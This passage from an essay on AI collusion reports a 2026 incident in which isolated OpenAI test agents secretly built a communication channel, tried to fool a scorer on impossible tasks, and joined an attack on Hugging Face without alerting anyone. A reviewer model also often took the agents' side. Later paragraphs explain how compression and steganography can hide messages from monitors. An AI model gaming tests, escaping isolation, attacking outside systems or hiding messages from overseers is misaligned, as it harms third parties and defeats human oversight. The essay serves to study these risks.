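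Drexler's argument can weaken even if the designer and critic aren't copies of each other. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, which would raise *q* even if the two had never interacted. Mistakes that such systems share can also look like collusion or, as the Gradient Institute warns, like genuine agreement. Researchers have started to audit groups for collusion, as in *Colosseum* (2026), but any such audit has to distinguish collusion from shared mistakes. Drexler's argument is persuasive for the separately trained services he had in mind, but much less so for ten services built on one foundation model.

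### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

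Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the way the instructions required. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents believed, wrongly, that a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any cheating, so they set out to learn how it worked and how to fool it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and often found several motives in one agent:

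| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents were trying mainly to understand the scorer and less to steal answers, though they didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

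In this group, Grinbaum saw a collective order that nobody had set up. While active, one agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Members could ask others to wait, or veto a plan. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent appears to have complied. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

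Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This looks like altruism, but it may have cost them little. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of *N* other agents by *d* each. If it gives another agent's success *w* times as much weight as its own, it should volunteer when

*w* × *N* × *d* > *p*.

If 300 others would each gain one percentage point, an agent with a 2% chance of passing needs a *w* of only about 0.007, and one with a 50% chance needs about 0.17. Recruiters did look for agents that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One agent proposed a type of experiment, then cancelled its own version when it decided the risk to its task was too great.

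The agents didn't seem to free-ride on each other's work, unlike the reasoning models in the public goods games. This may be because an agent gives up very little by sharing a discovery. A way to cheat the scorer could help every agent that learns it, whereas a fish can feed only one.

OpenAI also investigated the incident. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, and adds that they were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour emerged more than two months earlier and that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. One of the independent investigators, giving a personal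 view in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise a large project that nobody assigned to them, but it doesn't establish that any of them had a large-scale goal. Almost all the agents in the sample wanted something that would help with the scoring of one test. The agent that had sent so many assignments hoped the attack would lead to the systems that ran its own task, and it seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection to those systems. An agent that wanted lasting power would have had good reason to continue. The agents' interest in shared credentials shows that they also sought broadly useful resources, but an agent can seek such resources only as a means to pass a test.

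The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers.

OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and no contact with the others, much as a company might arrange bounded services. Their general ability helped them get around this arrangement. A program that can only score molecules wouldn't recognise a message from another program, let alone answer it. The agents involved were also very similar, with about 95% running on one internal research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents on the two models cooperated, but both models came from OpenAI, so we can't tell from this case whether services from rival developers would have cooperated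 so readily.

General ability also allowed the agents to recognise that the attack was wrong. Many noted that it was outside their task, and at least one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. But none alerted a person, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some instead raised their concerns with the group itself, on the message board.

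The investigation had a similar problem with its own reviewers. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, analysed most of it. They found it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out.

### Reading the messages

Ngo thought a collective would be easier to inspect if its members could send each other only limited information, much as human language carries far less than human thought. Hobson agreed that a tight limit could be revealing. If agents have one vital bit of information and gigabytes of slightly useful data but can send only one bit, people know that the bit they send is important.

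But a limit also gives agents a reason to compress their messages, and Hobson pointed out that perfectly compressed data looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. Suppose a reader can correctly predict each digit in a message of ones and zeros 90% of the time. An agent could compress a long message of this kind to about 47% of its length without losing information, after which nobody could predict the next digit better than by tossing a coin. Compression removes the regular patterns that code-breakers often look for.

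The message board in the Hugging Face incident partly supports both. Entries were limited in length, and the agents wrote in dense abbreviations that the investigators struggled to interpret without a lot of context. The agents also got around the limit by splitting files across entries. The investigators identified 5,855 files in more than a million entries, or about 180 entries per file. They could still work out who had asked whom for help and how the attack developed, partly because they could also read the agents' private reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI made plans to monitor that reasoning more.

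In the drug programme, if the company limited the length of each message, it would therefore need to limit the total length as well. It could also require ordinary sentences and have an unrelated model reword each message before delivering it. Rewording would help against *steganography*, hiding secret messages in innocent-looking text, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a form of collusion. But these measures work only on channels the company knows about, and the agents in OpenAI's test weren't supposed to have a channel at all.
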